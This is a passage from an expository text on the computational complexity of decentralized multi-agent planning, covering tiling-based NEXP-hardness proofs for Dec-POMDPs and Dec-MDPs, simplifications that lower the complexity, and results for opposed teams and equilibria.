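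The equality automaton compares the digits in pairs and fails at the first mismatch. The corner automaton fails if any of player 1's digits is a 1. The neighbour automata use the fact that adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its right-hand end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the other digits alone. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary and 12 is 1100, so the pairs of digits, read from the right, are (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The right-neighbour automaton checks that the column numbers follow this pattern, with any number of (1,0) pairs, then one (0,1) pair, then only equal pairs. It also checks that all the pairs in the row numbers are equal. The lower-neighbour automaton swaps the roles of columns and rows. Chance alternates between the players and starts with the least significant digits so that the automata can read the pairs in this order.

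On a board with side 1,024, a state that stored both squares would have about 1.1 trillion possible values. With the automata, the state can take fewer than 3,000 values before the players name their tiles. Each player sees only the digits of its own square, not the automata.

If n is not a power of two, the game can use the next larger power. Extra automata then detect squares outside the real board, and the reward for those draws is 0 whatever the players answer.

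### Why the translation is correct

If a valid tiling exists, the players can agree on one before the game and each answer with the tile it assigns to their square. Their answers pass every check, whichever squares are drawn, so the expected reward is 0.

Conversely, suppose that some joint policy has an expected reward of 0. No reward is positive and each pair of squares has probability 1/n⁴, so a single pair that failed a check would make the expected reward negative. The tiles therefore pass for every pair of squares. They pass when the squares coincide, so both players use the same tiling. They pass when player 1 is in the corner, so this tiling has tile 0 there, and they pass when the squares are neighbours, so all neighbouring tiles form allowed pairs. The tiling is therefore valid. Randomising cannot help a team that has no valid tiling, because some deterministic joint policy is always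 optimal.

The same-square check prevents the players from using two different tilings. Suppose the only allowed pairs are tile 0 to the left of tile 1 and tile 0 above tile 1. A 2 × 2 board then has no valid tiling, because the top right square would have to hold 1 to match the square on its left and 0 to match the square below it. But if player 1 always names 0 and player 2 always names 1, they pass the corner check and both neighbour checks in every draw. They fail only the same-square check, which applies in a quarter of the draws, so their expected reward is −1/4.

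A computer can construct the game in polynomial time, and its horizon is shorter than its number of states, as the theorem requires. A fast planner for two-player teams would therefore solve tiling quickly, along with every other problem in NEXP. Larger teams are no easier, since the extra players can be given nothing to do. With checks added for the other three corners, the game can also encode Gottesman and Irani's version of tiling, in which the tiles are fixed. Team planning is therefore hard even for a family of games that all have the same tiles and rules and differ only in board size.

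### A board of four squares and a board of a million

Take a 2 × 2 board and two tile types, 0 and 1. The only allowed horizontal pair is 0 to the left of 1, the only allowed vertical pair is 0 above 0, and the corner tile is 0. Each row must read 0 1, so the right-hand column contains two 1s, which the vertical rule forbids, and no valid tiling exists.

The game uses four coin flips, which give 16 equally likely pairs of squares. Every joint policy fails on at least one pair, so none can earn more than −1/16. The players achieve exactly −1/16 if both use the tiling in which every row is 0 1.

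| Squares drawn | Pairs | Tiles named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same square | 4 | identical | pass |
| Player 2 directly to the right | 2 | 0 and 1 | pass |
| Player 2 directly below, left column | 1 | 0 and 0 | pass |
| Player 2 directly below, right column | 1 | 1 and 1 | fail |
| Any other pair | 8 | any, with 0 in the corner | pass |

If they both put a 0 in the bottom right square instead, they also break the horizontal rule in the bottom row and earn −2/16.

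On a board with side 1,024, each column or row number has ten binary digits, so the game consists of 40 coin flips and one choice of tiles. A player can receive any of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) squares, and its policy needs an entry for each. With only two tile types, the number of possible policies for one player has 315,653 decimal digits. Doubling the side of the board adds four steps to the game and makes each policy four times as long.

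Checking a proposed tiling of this board is easy, since it has only about two million pairs of neighbouring squares, but finding one is hard. A joint policy that fails on a single pair of squares has an expected reward of −1/2⁴⁰, about a trillionth below 0. Because this gap of 1/n⁴ is so small, the proof does not show whether planning to a modest accuracy is also hard.

### When the players together see the whole state

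In the tiling game, nobody sees how the two squares relate. If this hidden part of the state caused the difficulty, planning might be easier in a Dec-MDP, where the players' combined observations always identify the state.

For three or more players, Bernstein and colleagues ruled this out in their first paper. They add a third player who sees the full state but has only one action, and so cannot help the others or tell them anything. Together, the players' observations now identify the state, and the problem is as hard as before. Adding an idle observer to a one-player POMDP in the same way shows that two-player Dec-MDPs are at least PSPACE-hard. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether they are NEXP-hard, and suggested that they might belong to co-NEXP, the class obtained from NEXP by swapping the yes and no answers.

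The 2002 journal version, which added Robert Givan as an author, proved that two-player Dec-MDPs are also NEXP-complete. The obstacle was that each part of the state, including the relation between the squares, now has to be visible to at least one player, and a player who knows this relation before naming a tile can cheat. On the board where the only allowed pair is 0 followed by 1, player 1 can always name 0, while player 2 names 0 if the squares coincide and 1 otherwise. They pass every check even though no valid tiling exists.

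Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem by having the game compute the relation only after the players have named their tiles. By then the state no longer contains the digits of the squares, so the players have to repeat them. The new game has five phases.

| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | Chance fixes the position and value of one digit in each player's square |
| Generate | 2 log n + 1 | Chance draws the remaining digits, and each player sees its own square |
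| Query | 1 | Each player names a tile |
| Echo | 2 log n | The players repeat their squares digit by digit, and automata work out the relation |
| Test | 1 | The game applies the checks to the tiles |

The total is 4 log n + 4 steps, or 44 on the board with side 1,024. Both players can see the automata during the echo phase, when it is too late to change their tiles.

The players could still cheat by repeating false digits that make their squares appear far apart, so that no check on the tiles applies. The select phase deters this by choosing one digit of each player's square to store in the state. If a player repeats that digit wrongly, the team receives −1. Someone must see the stored digit, so the game shows it to the player's partner, and the player never knows which of its own digits is being checked.

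The easy direction is the same as before: the players agree on a valid tiling, answer from it and repeat their squares truthfully. The other direction takes any joint policy with an expected reward of 0 and extracts a valid tiling from it in three stages.

The first is to show that the players repeat their squares truthfully. A player sees the same things whichever of its digits is under check, so if it misreported a digit in some situation, it would also misreport it when that digit was under check, and the expected reward would be negative. On the board with side 1,024, where each square has 20 digits, a player who always misreports one particular digit lowers the team's expected reward by at least 1/20. However, the partner knows which digit is under check and could hint at it by misreporting its own digits, which would change the automata that both players see. Bernstein and colleagues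 rule this out by going through the digits in order. As long as both players have been truthful so far, their digits carry no hint, so the next digit must be truthful as well.

Next, we show that the players answer from a single tiling. Each player now knows one digit of its partner's square, and its choice of tile could depend on that digit. If the digit differs from the player's own digit in the same position, the player knows that the squares are different. If the two digits agree, the squares may be the same, and Bernstein and colleagues call the situation dangerous. Any dangerous situation for player 1 can occur together with any dangerous situation for player 2 that has the same square. The players then repeat identical squares, so they must have named the same tile, whichever digits they saw. In dangerous situations, therefore, the tile depends only on the square, and these answers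 define one tiling.

This tiling is valid. Two horizontal neighbours have the same row number, so their squares have at least one digit in common. With positive probability the game selects such a digit for both players, which makes both situations dangerous. The players then name the tiles assigned to those two squares, and the game checks them against the horizontal rule. The same argument covers vertical neighbours, which have the same column number. When both players have the corner square, they must both name tile 0.

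### The same question for a single player

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had settled the one-player versions in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). With short horizons, the classes compare as follows.

| Who decides | What they see | Complexity | What a policy specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | the state | P-complete | one action per state and step |
| One player | nothing | NP-complete | one action per step |
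| One player | an observation | PSPACE-complete | one action per history |
| Two or more, as a team | private observations | NEXP-complete | one action per history, for each player |

A fully informed player can plan in polynomial time, but because the problem is P-complete, highly parallel computers most likely cannot speed this up much. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even with unlimited computation before play, a partly informed player most likely could not store a plan of polynomial size that would let it find its optimal actions quickly during play.

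The tiling game becomes easy if one player sees both squares and names both tiles. That player can answer each pair of squares separately and needs only one suitable pair of tiles for each type of square pair, whether or not a valid tiling exists. With two players, player 1 must name the same tile for a given square whatever square player 2 has, so that tile has to fit the tiles player 2 would name for all the neighbouring squares.

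### What the theorem rules out

No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, even with two players and a short horizon. This result depends on no unproven assumption, because P and NEXP are provably different. The same reasoning shows that the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed positive power of the input's length. Because a Dec-POMDP is a special case of a POMG, the bound also applies to finding the best joint policy in a POMG. Researchers later extended the tiling construction to opposed teams.

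A still higher bound depends on the conjecture that EXP and NEXP are different. If they are, every exact algorithm needs super-exponential time on some instances. In their first paper, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the problems most likely take doubly exponential time, which is how long it takes to try every joint policy. The journal version states only the super-exponential bound, which is much weaker.

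Most complexity theorists believe that EXP and NEXP differ, but this conjecture is at least as strong as the more famous one that P and NP differ. Padding each input of any NEXP problem with exponentially many blank symbols gives a problem in NP, because the guessing machine runs in polynomial time relative to the longer input. If P equalled NP, an ordinary computer could solve the padded problem in polynomial time, which is exponential time relative to the original input, so EXP would equal NEXP. But Gottesman and Irani point out that P and NP could differ even if EXP and NEXP are equal, though they think this unlikely.

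The short horizon strengthens the hardness result, because even short games are hard. The proof that a guessing machine can answer in exponential time also depends on the short horizon, because a policy for a game with exponentially many steps would be far too long to guess in that time.

Long horizons make planning harder even for one fully informed player. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal in an MDP is EXP-complete when the horizon is written in binary. This settled a question open since 1987. Backward induction stores only one value per state at a time, but those values can become exponentially long numbers. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve all POMDPs, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 for several ways of measuring long-run reward. Bernstein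 and colleagues note that the same holds for Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs, and for two-player Dec-MDPs, since adding an idle player who sees the state turns a POMDP into a two-player Dec-MDP.

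## Which simplifications make team planning easier

Finding an optimal policy is intractable for team problems in general. A planner can simplify the task by accepting a good policy that may not be optimal, shortening the game, limiting the players' memory, or considering only teams whose members barely affect each other. Some of these simplifications greatly reduce the complexity, while others do not reduce it at all.

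### Accepting a near-optimal policy

The tiling proof does not rule out a fast approximate planner, because a policy that fails on a single pair of squares loses only 1/n⁴ in expected reward. Repeating the game would not fix this gap in the proof, because the players would need about n⁴ rounds to be likely to meet the bad pair.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, closed this gap by treating a team as the provers in a multi-prover interactive proof. In such a proof, a verifier with limited computing time and access to random numbers checks whether a statement is true by questioning two or more provers, who have unlimited computing power and may lie. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. If the statement is true, they have a strategy that always convinces the verifier. If it is false,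 the verifier rejects it with probability at least 2/3, whatever they do.

The provers correspond to the players, a question to an observation, an answer to an action and a strategy to a joint policy. The verifier becomes the rules of the game, which give a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts. The team optimum is therefore 1 if the statement is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. Complexity theorists had shown by 1991 that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in NEXP, and soon afterwards that two provers and one round of questions are enough. A planner that could estimate the team optimum to within 0.3 would therefore solve every problem in NEXP. With a single prover, the same set-up covers exactly PSPACE, so adding a second prover raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP, as adding a second player to a POMDP does.

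The gap between 1 and 1/3 is so large because the provers in an interactive proof must answer with values of a polynomial that encodes the whole table of tiles. If they answered with the tiles themselves, a random check would almost always miss a single wrong tile. Two different polynomials of degree 3, with arithmetic modulo 101, agree on at most 3 of the 101 possible inputs, so a random input exposes the difference with probability at least 98/101. One wrong tile therefore changes nearly all the answers. The verifier asks further questions to check that the provers are answering from such a polynomial and that the encoded tiling obeys the rules.

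If a verifier needs more memory than a state with polynomially many values can hold, the players can do part of the bookkeeping themselves, under random spot checks like those in the echo phase of the Dec-MDP proof. One spot check may have only a small chance of catching a lie, but that chance shrinks only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a game of modest length can repeat the questioning until a cheating team is almost certain to fail.

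Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, concludes that approximate team planning is as hard as exact planning, so many practical algorithms can offer only rough guarantees or none. Allen also cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can plan near-optimally for a single player in a POMDP unless P equals PSPACE.

### Playing only a few steps

In a one-step game, each player sees one observation and acts once. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) studies a version without probabilities. Two agents each observe one item from a list and choose one of a few decisions. A table gives the acceptable pairs of decisions for every pair of observations. The question is whether the agents, without communicating, can follow rules that always produce an acceptable pair.

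If each agent has two possible decisions, a computer can check in linear time whether the agents can avoid every forbidden combination. Each agent's choice for each item is a true-or-false variable, and each forbidden combination is a condition on two variables. Setting one variable can force the values of others, so any contradiction soon appears.

If one agent has three possible decisions, the problem is NP-complete, because the agents' rules can encode a solution to a logical formula. Agent 1 sees a variable's name and answers true or false. Agent 2 sees one of two cards for a pair of variables, a and b. One card offers the answers "both true", "only a true" and "neither of these", and the other offers "only b true", "both false" and "neither of these". The table requires agent 2's descriptions to match agent 1's answers for a and b.

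Agent 2 could still avoid committing by answering "neither of these" on both cards. The table prevents this with an extra question to agent 1, who must answer yes if agent 2 says "neither" on the first card and no if it says so on the second. Agent 1 can give only one answer, so agent 2 must give a true description on one of the cards. The condition "a or b or c" then becomes a rule about one decision by each agent. If agent 2 says that a and b are both false, agent 1 must say that c is true.

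When agents want the lowest expected cost instead of a guarantee, the problem is hard even if each agent has only two possible decisions. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved this in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, even for costs of 0 and 1. In their example, two sensors each send one bit to a center, which announces a signal only if both bits are 1. If the sensors' readings are independent given whether a signal is present, each sensor's best rule is a threshold on how strongly its reading favors a signal. With 20 possible readings per sensor, that leaves only 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of rules to compare. Without this independence, the best rules need not be thresholds, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible pairs, and the problem is NP-complete even if the two readings together always reveal the truth.

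Roy Radner showed that in one-step teams with quadratic costs and normally distributed observations, rules that no single player can improve are also the best for the team. Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the failure of this result when choices are discrete. Improving one player's rule at a time is still relatively easy, but there is no simple test for whether the final rules are the best for the team.

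A computer can quickly find suitable rules for some one-step problems without probabilities. For example, it can do so if one agent can infer what the other has observed, or if both measure the same quantity with a small, bounded error, so that each agent's observation limits the other's to a few neighboring values.

Tsitsiklis and Athans suggested looking for approximate algorithms instead. Later work on interactive proofs ruled out a good approximation for the general one-step problem in the worst case. If the players have enough possible decisions, it is NP-hard to distinguish teams that can always succeed from teams that can succeed at most 1% of the time.

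The one-step team problem is a Dec-POMDP with a horizon of one, as Liu and Zhang note in their hardness proof. It is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete because a policy needs only one action for each observation, so a machine can guess and check it in polynomial time. The same is true for any fixed number of steps. With ten possible observations at each of three steps, one player's policy has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 entries, one for each observation history. The NEXP-hardness proof needs a horizon that grows with the problem.

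### Playing forever

Without a finite horizon, planning is undecidable for teams because it is already undecidable for one player. If a lone player sees nothing, its policy is just a sequence of actions, and the hidden state behaves like a finite machine that reads the sequence and makes random moves. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence makes it accept with more than a given probability. Longer sequences may keep getting closer to the threshold, and there is no general bound on how long a search must continue. Madani, Hanks and Condon built their proof for POMDPs on this result.

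Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, makes approximation possible in principle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 5% less than the one before, the rewards after step 104 add up to less than 0.1. A planner could therefore solve only the first 104 steps, although that is still a very large team problem. Whether the exact optimum exceeds a given number remains undecidable.

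### Limiting the players' memory

A memoryless policy gives one action for each observation, whatever came before. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *Competition adds complexity* (2007) that deciding whether a team of two or more players has a memoryless joint policy with positive expected reward is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a nondeterministic machine can guess a joint policy, which takes no more space than the game's own tables, and then compute its expected reward in polynomial time. Once the policy is fixed, the state follows a Markov chain, so the machine can compute the reward by updating the probability of each state at each step. The problem is NP-hard because the one-player version already is.

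Memoryless play prevents players from reasoning about their partner's history even when they need to, which can greatly reduce the team's reward. In the three-step tiger problem, the best joint policy earns about 5.2 because each player opens a door only if it has heard two matching growls. A memoryless player cannot tell whether a growl confirms an earlier one, so the best memoryless joint policy is to listen three times, for a reward of −6.

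Even near-optimal memoryless policies are hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy for a single player that comes within a fixed percentage of the best one, or one that does at least as well as the average of all memoryless policies.

A finite-state controller gives a player a small, fixed amount of memory. It has a few internal states, and the current internal state and the latest observation determine both the player's action and the next internal state. A controller with one internal state is a memoryless policy. In the three-step tiger problem, three internal states are enough to play optimally: one for the start, one for "heard left" and one for "heard right".

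If the number of internal states is part of the input and written out in full, a controller is short enough to guess and easy to evaluate, so planning with controllers is also NP-complete. This holds even in discounted games that never end, because the value of a fixed set of controllers is the solution of a system of linear equations. But Allen points out that the algorithms for fixed-size controllers generally find suboptimal policies. The best controller of a given size may also be much worse than the best policy with unlimited memory.

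### Limiting how the players affect each other

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for restrictions on the game that would let each player plan with less information. In their running example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot always knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves may fail.

In this game, the state splits into a local state for each robot. A robot's next position and what it sees depend only on its own position and move, so transitions and observations are both independent. The two positions together make up the whole state, so the game is a Dec-MDP. The robots are connected only through their shared reward.

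Independence of transitions and observations means that one robot's history gives no information about its partner's. The probability distribution of the second robot's position depends only on that robot's policy, not on what the first robot has seen. Joint observability then implies that each robot knows its own local state exactly, because its partner's observations could not resolve any uncertainty about it.

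A robot therefore needs only its current position and the time to choose an action. On a 10 × 10 grid with a horizon of 20, its policy has 2,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible histories. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that planning for this class is NP-complete. Planning is still NP-hard because the class includes one-step problems in which chance first sends each player to a random local state.

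This result depends on a game description that lists every local state. The tiling game would belong to the same class if its state stored both squares, since chance draws them independently, but its tables would then be exponentially larger than the tiling instance. To keep the description short, the game instead uses automata that track both players' digits together, which makes the transitions dependent.

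### Independent players who do not see their own states

Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether planning becomes easier if the transitions and observations are independent but the players together do not see the whole state. It does fall to a lower class, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Since the players' local histories are statistically independent, the expected reward at step h is

Σ p₁(s₁, a₁) p₂(s₂, a₂) R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂)

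where pᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the probability that player i is in local state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ at that step. Each player's policy matters only through these probabilities, and a table of them for all steps has polynomial size.

A computer can fill in one player's table by walking through the tree of that player's histories, guessing an action at each one and adding up the probabilities. It can discard each action after using it, because each history occurs only once in the tree. It then does the same for the other player and combines the two tables. This procedure fails in a general team problem, where the reward depends on how the players' histories are correlated.

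The procedure needs only polynomial memory. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that any problem solvable in polynomial memory with guessing is also solvable in polynomial memory without it, so this problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because adding an idle partner to any POMDP gives an instance of it. Each player still has to remember its own history to estimate its own local state, but it no longer has to reason about its partner's. The argument fails if both local states also depend on a hidden common factor, such as weather that neither player can see, because the players' histories are then correlated.

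### Goals and independent rewards

A common goal does not help on its own. Goldman and Zilberstein end the tiling game with a goal state that the players reach only if their tiles pass, and the problem stays NEXP-complete. A goal can make planning easy when transitions and observations are also independent and the state is jointly observable. If the robots have a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each can plan its own quickest route, and the problem is P-complete.

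When there are several possible meeting places, a planner can compute the robots' routes to each and choose the best pair of routes, provided that no robot would gain by changing its destination along the way. Otherwise, a robot delayed by failed moves might do better to head for a nearer meeting place, even though its partner cannot know that it has changed its destination.

Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, considered the reverse case, in which only the rewards are independent. Each player's reward depends on its own local state and action, and the team's reward is, for example, the sum. Planning is still NEXP-complete, because a player's actions can change its partner's local state and observations. The penalty for mismatched tiles therefore doesn't have to depend on both players' actions at once. One player's action can change the other's local state,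 and the other's own reward can depend on that change.

Allen and Zilberstein also settled two cases that earlier researchers had left open. In both, each player sees its own local state exactly and the rewards simply add up:

- **Event-driven interaction.** One player's action has a different effect if the other has already done something, such as completing a task that the first one depends on. Planning is NEXP-complete in general. It falls to NP if the number of such dependencies grows only logarithmically with the number of states, because a known algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dependencies.
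- **State-dependent actions.** The players affect each other only by changing which actions are available. In the standard example, two people who otherwise ignore each other share one rowboat, and neither can use it after the other has taken it across the stream. Researchers knew only that this problem was NP-hard, but it is NEXP-complete.

In both cases, a player learns something about its partner's past when it finds that a task has become possible or that the boat has gone, so its best action can again depend on its whole history.

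If transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, a Dec-MDP splits into separate MDPs, one per player, each solvable in polynomial time.

Despite these worst-case results, Allen and Zilberstein note that specialized methods solve interesting examples of both event-driven and state-dependent problems, and they call average-case difficulty a vital open problem. In his dissertation, Allen proposes a measure of how much the players influence the game and each other's information. He finds that this measure correlates with how hard the problems are to solve with exact dynamic programming.

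The table gives the complexity of planning for a team of two or more players. Unless otherwise noted, the horizon is finite and smaller than the number of states.

| Assumption | Complexity | What a player's action may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete | its whole history |
| A near-optimal policy is enough | NEXP-complete | its whole history |
| Unlimited horizon | undecidable | a history of any length |
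| One step, or any fixed number of steps | NP-complete | a short history |
| Memoryless policies | NP-complete | its latest observation |
| Independent transitions and observations | PSPACE-complete | its whole history |
| The same, with joint observability | NP-complete | its local state and the time |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete | its local state and the time |
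| Joint observability and independent rewards only | NEXP-complete | its whole history |
| Event-driven interaction | NEXP-complete; in NP with few dependencies | its whole history |
| State-dependent actions | NEXP-complete | its whole history |
| Joint observability, with transitions, observations and rewards all independent | P-complete | its local state and the time |

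## Opposed players and equilibria

When players have different rewards, there is no team optimum. A planner can instead seek an equilibrium or a policy that does well against every possible opponent.

### Winning whatever the other team does

Goldsmith and Mundhenk study games between two teams, Red and Blue, with k players each. They ask whether Red has a joint policy that gives every Red player a positive expected reward, whatever joint policy Blue follows. All policies are deterministic, and the horizon is no longer than the game's description. When each team has at least two players, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle.

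An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers any question from a given class in a single step. A machine for NEXP^NP can guess and compute for exponential time, and can also query an oracle for NP. Its queries can be exponentially long, so the oracle can search through complete Blue policies. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) describes the same class without an oracle, using questions of the form "is there an exponentially long y such that every exponentially long z passes a quick check?" Team planning questions have the same form but without the "every z" condition.

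The class contains NEXP and is probably larger, but nobody has proved that it is larger. The two would be equal if P equalled NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm could then replace the oracle.

To see that the question belongs to the class, suppose the machine guesses Red's joint policy and then builds a larger game in which only Blue acts. Each state of this game records the whole sequence of states so far, so the machine can work out Red's actions and account for them in the transition probabilities. Each Blue player observes its entire history at once and receives the reward of one Red player. A policy that depends on Blue's history in the original game is therefore memoryless in the larger one.

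The machine uses the oracle to check whether some memoryless joint policy for Blue leaves at least one of these rewards at zero or below. This problem is in NP for the same reason that team planning with memoryless policies is. The machine accepts Red's policy if no such Blue policy exists.

### A tiling that nobody can continue

To prove hardness, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a two-stage tiling problem, which is to decide whether the board has a valid tiling whose bottom row cannot be the top row of any valid tiling.

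On a 2 × 2 board with tiles 0 and 1, suppose equal tiles may stand side by side and the vertical rules allow 0 above 0 and 0 above 1. Red can put a row of 0s above a row of 1s. No valid tiling starts with a row of 1s because nothing may stand below a 1, so the answer is yes. If the rules also allowed 1 above 0, every valid row could start a new tiling, and the answer would be no.

The proof turns this problem into a game between two Red and two Blue players. As in the proof for a single team, each player sees one square and names a tile for it. The game has three parts that run in parallel. The first tests Red's tiling and gives Red an expected reward of 1 if it is valid and a negative total if it is not. The second tests Blue's tiling and subtracts 1 from Red's reward for each test that Blue passes. The third compares Red's bottom row with Blue's top row and gives Red 1 if they differ. If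 Red's tiling is valid, Red's expected rewards are as follows.

| What Blue does | Red's tiling | Blue's tiling | Comparison of rows | Total for Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from Red's bottom row with a valid tiling | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a valid tiling with a different top row | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses an invalid tiling | 1 | above −1 | 0 or 1 | above 0 |

Red therefore has a policy that always earns a positive reward exactly when it has a tiling that Blue cannot continue.

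Goldsmith and Mundhenk also simplify the tests. The game of Bernstein and colleagues draws two squares independently, so most draws test nothing. The newer game draws only identical or neighbouring squares, and the players cannot tell which kind of pair they have. On a board with side 1,024, there are 3,143,680 equally likely draws. Passing earns 1 and failing loses 4,194,304, so failing on even one of these draws makes the team's expected reward negative.

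### How many players this takes

The proof needs at least two players on each team, because a lone player who saw both squares could pass the tests without a valid tiling. Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore left open the complexity of games with one player against one, or one against many.

Allen (2015) tried to close this gap in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* but ended up changing the problem. The original problem requires Red to succeed even against a Blue team that ruins its own reward to hurt Red. Allen calls this "all-out" competition and proposes a "self-preserving" version, in which Red's policy must earn Red a positive reward against at least one Blue policy and against every Blue policy that earns Blue a positive reward. Allen proves that the self-preserving problem is complete for the same class, NEXP with an NP oracle,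 for teams of any size, including one player against one. The proof works with single players because Red and Blue check each other's tiles, and both lose if the tiles clash.

The theorem is doubtful when Blue has only one player. In Allen's game, each side gains 1 if the two tiles fit and loses 1 if they clash. Two random squares on an N × N board coincide or touch with probability at most 5/N², so on a large board a Blue player who names arbitrary tiles still expects a reward of almost 1. The proof requires a positive expected reward to force Blue to answer from a valid tiling, but in this case it does not.

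Larger penalties might repair that step, but a more general obstacle remains. Once a machine has guessed Red's policy, a lone Blue player faces a one-player problem on an exponentially large tree of histories. A deterministic algorithm can work backwards through this tree and list, at each history, every pair of rewards for Red and Blue that Blue can still bring about. Each reward has polynomially many digits, so there are at most exponentially many pairs, and the computation takes exponential time. The machine therefore needs no oracle, which puts the problem in NEXP. Allen's result could then hold for a lone Blue player only if the two classes were equal. The objection does not apply to Blue teams of two or more, because their members cannot combine their histories.

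Li and colleagues settle the all-out question for games described by short rules. With chance moves, the question is NEXP-complete if Blue is a single player, whether Red is a single player or a team. If Blue is a team, it is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, even if Red is a single player who sees everything.

In the proof for games with one player on each side, Blue tries to catch mistakes in Red's choice of tiles. Chance shows Red a random square of an N × N board, and Red names a tile for it. Without seeing the square or the tile, Blue names two neighbouring squares and a tile for each, chosen so that the two tiles clash. Red receives 0 if its tile breaks a rule for the corner or the edge, ½ if its square and tile match either of the squares Blue named and the tile Blue gave for it, and 1 otherwise.

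If Red answers from a valid tiling, at most one of the two halves of any accusation can be right, so Red's expected payoff is at least 1 − 1/(2N²). If Red's tiling contains a mistake, Blue can name it, and Red's expected payoff is at most 1 − 1/N². Red can therefore guarantee the higher expected payoff exactly when a valid tiling exists. The game fits into the tables of a POMG if chance and Blue produce the digits of their squares in turn, because small automata can then compare the squares as in the team proof.

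### Why an equilibrium is no easy substitute

Liu and Zhang show that even if a planner gives up on such guarantees and settles for an approximate equilibrium, finding one is PSPACE-hard, both for teams and for two opponents. To prove this, they take any POMDP and add an idle player with one possible observation and one possible action. The idle player's reward is the same as the original player's in the team version and its negative in the zero-sum version.

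The idle player has only one policy, so the original player's best reply to it is an optimal policy for the POMDP. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, the original player can gain at most ε by deviating, so its policy is within ε of optimal. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are no easier to find, because the idle player has no choices to correlate with. For example, if we add an idle player to a three-step, one-player tiger problem, every equilibrium gives the person in the corridor the optimal value of 2.7. A fast method for finding any of these three kinds of equilibrium would therefore solve POMDPs, for which even near-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard. Liu and Zhang use variants of this construction to show that neither shared information nor informative joint observations are enough on their own to make these games tractable.

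The one-step tiger problem has an equilibrium with a lower reward than the team optimum, and in other team problems the gap is much larger. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C once, without communicating, and receive the following shared reward.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player plays B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
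| **Player plays C** | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both playing B is a Nash equilibrium worth 1, because a player who switches alone gets 0. This would still be true if the optimal payoff were a million instead of 100, so there is no general limit on how much worse than the optimum an equilibrium can be. In another equilibrium, worth 50, each player tosses a separate coin to choose between A and C. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a central planner can treat such a game as a choice among joint actions, but that this hides a problem for players who choose separately, who may know that both A–A and C–C are optimal and still fail to pick the same one.

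Near-equilibria of team problems are easier to find than near-optimal policies, unless EXP equals NEXP. One procedure starts from any joint policy and lets one player at a time switch to a best reply whenever this raises the shared reward by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total over H steps cannot exceed H, so the procedure ends after at most H/ε switches. Each best reply takes exponential time to compute, and so does the whole procedure, whereas finding a near-optimal joint policy is NEXP-hard. The procedure is quicker because it can stop at a suboptimal equilibrium like B–B.

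Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because each player gets the same value in every Nash equilibrium. If rewards are neither shared nor opposite, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even in a one-step game with a known payoff table.

### One player on each side

Game theorists can efficiently solve a game between two opponents who remember everything they have seen and done, if the whole game is written out as a tree. A small card game illustrates how.

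Each player puts one coin in the pot. Player 1 draws a winning or a losing card with equal probability, and player 2 does not see it. Player 1 can fold and lose its coin, or bet a second one. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose its coin, or add a second coin to see the card, which decides who takes the pot.

Let w be the probability that player 1 bets with the winning card, and l the probability that it bets with the losing card. Its expected gain is 1.5w − 0.5l − 1 if player 2 always asks to see the card, and w + l − 1 if player 2 always folds. The most that player 1 can guarantee is the largest v for which

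v ≤ 1.5w − 0.5l − 1 and v ≤ w + l − 1, with w and l between 0 and 1.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The solution is w = 1, l = ⅓ and v = ⅓, so player 1 should always bet with the winning card and bluff a third of the time with the losing one. The best deterministic policy guarantees only 0, because player 2 can exploit a player who always bluffs or never does.

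In this game, player 1 acts only once. In a longer game, the probability of reaching an outcome is a product of several of a player's choices, and the payoff is no longer linear in the individual probabilities. The sequence form solves this by using the products themselves as variables. For each sequence σ of player 1's own moves, let x(σ) be the product of the probabilities with which player 1 chooses them. These variables satisfy linear equations:

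x(∅) = 1, and Σₐ x(σa) = x(σ) at each information set that player 1 reaches by the sequence σ.

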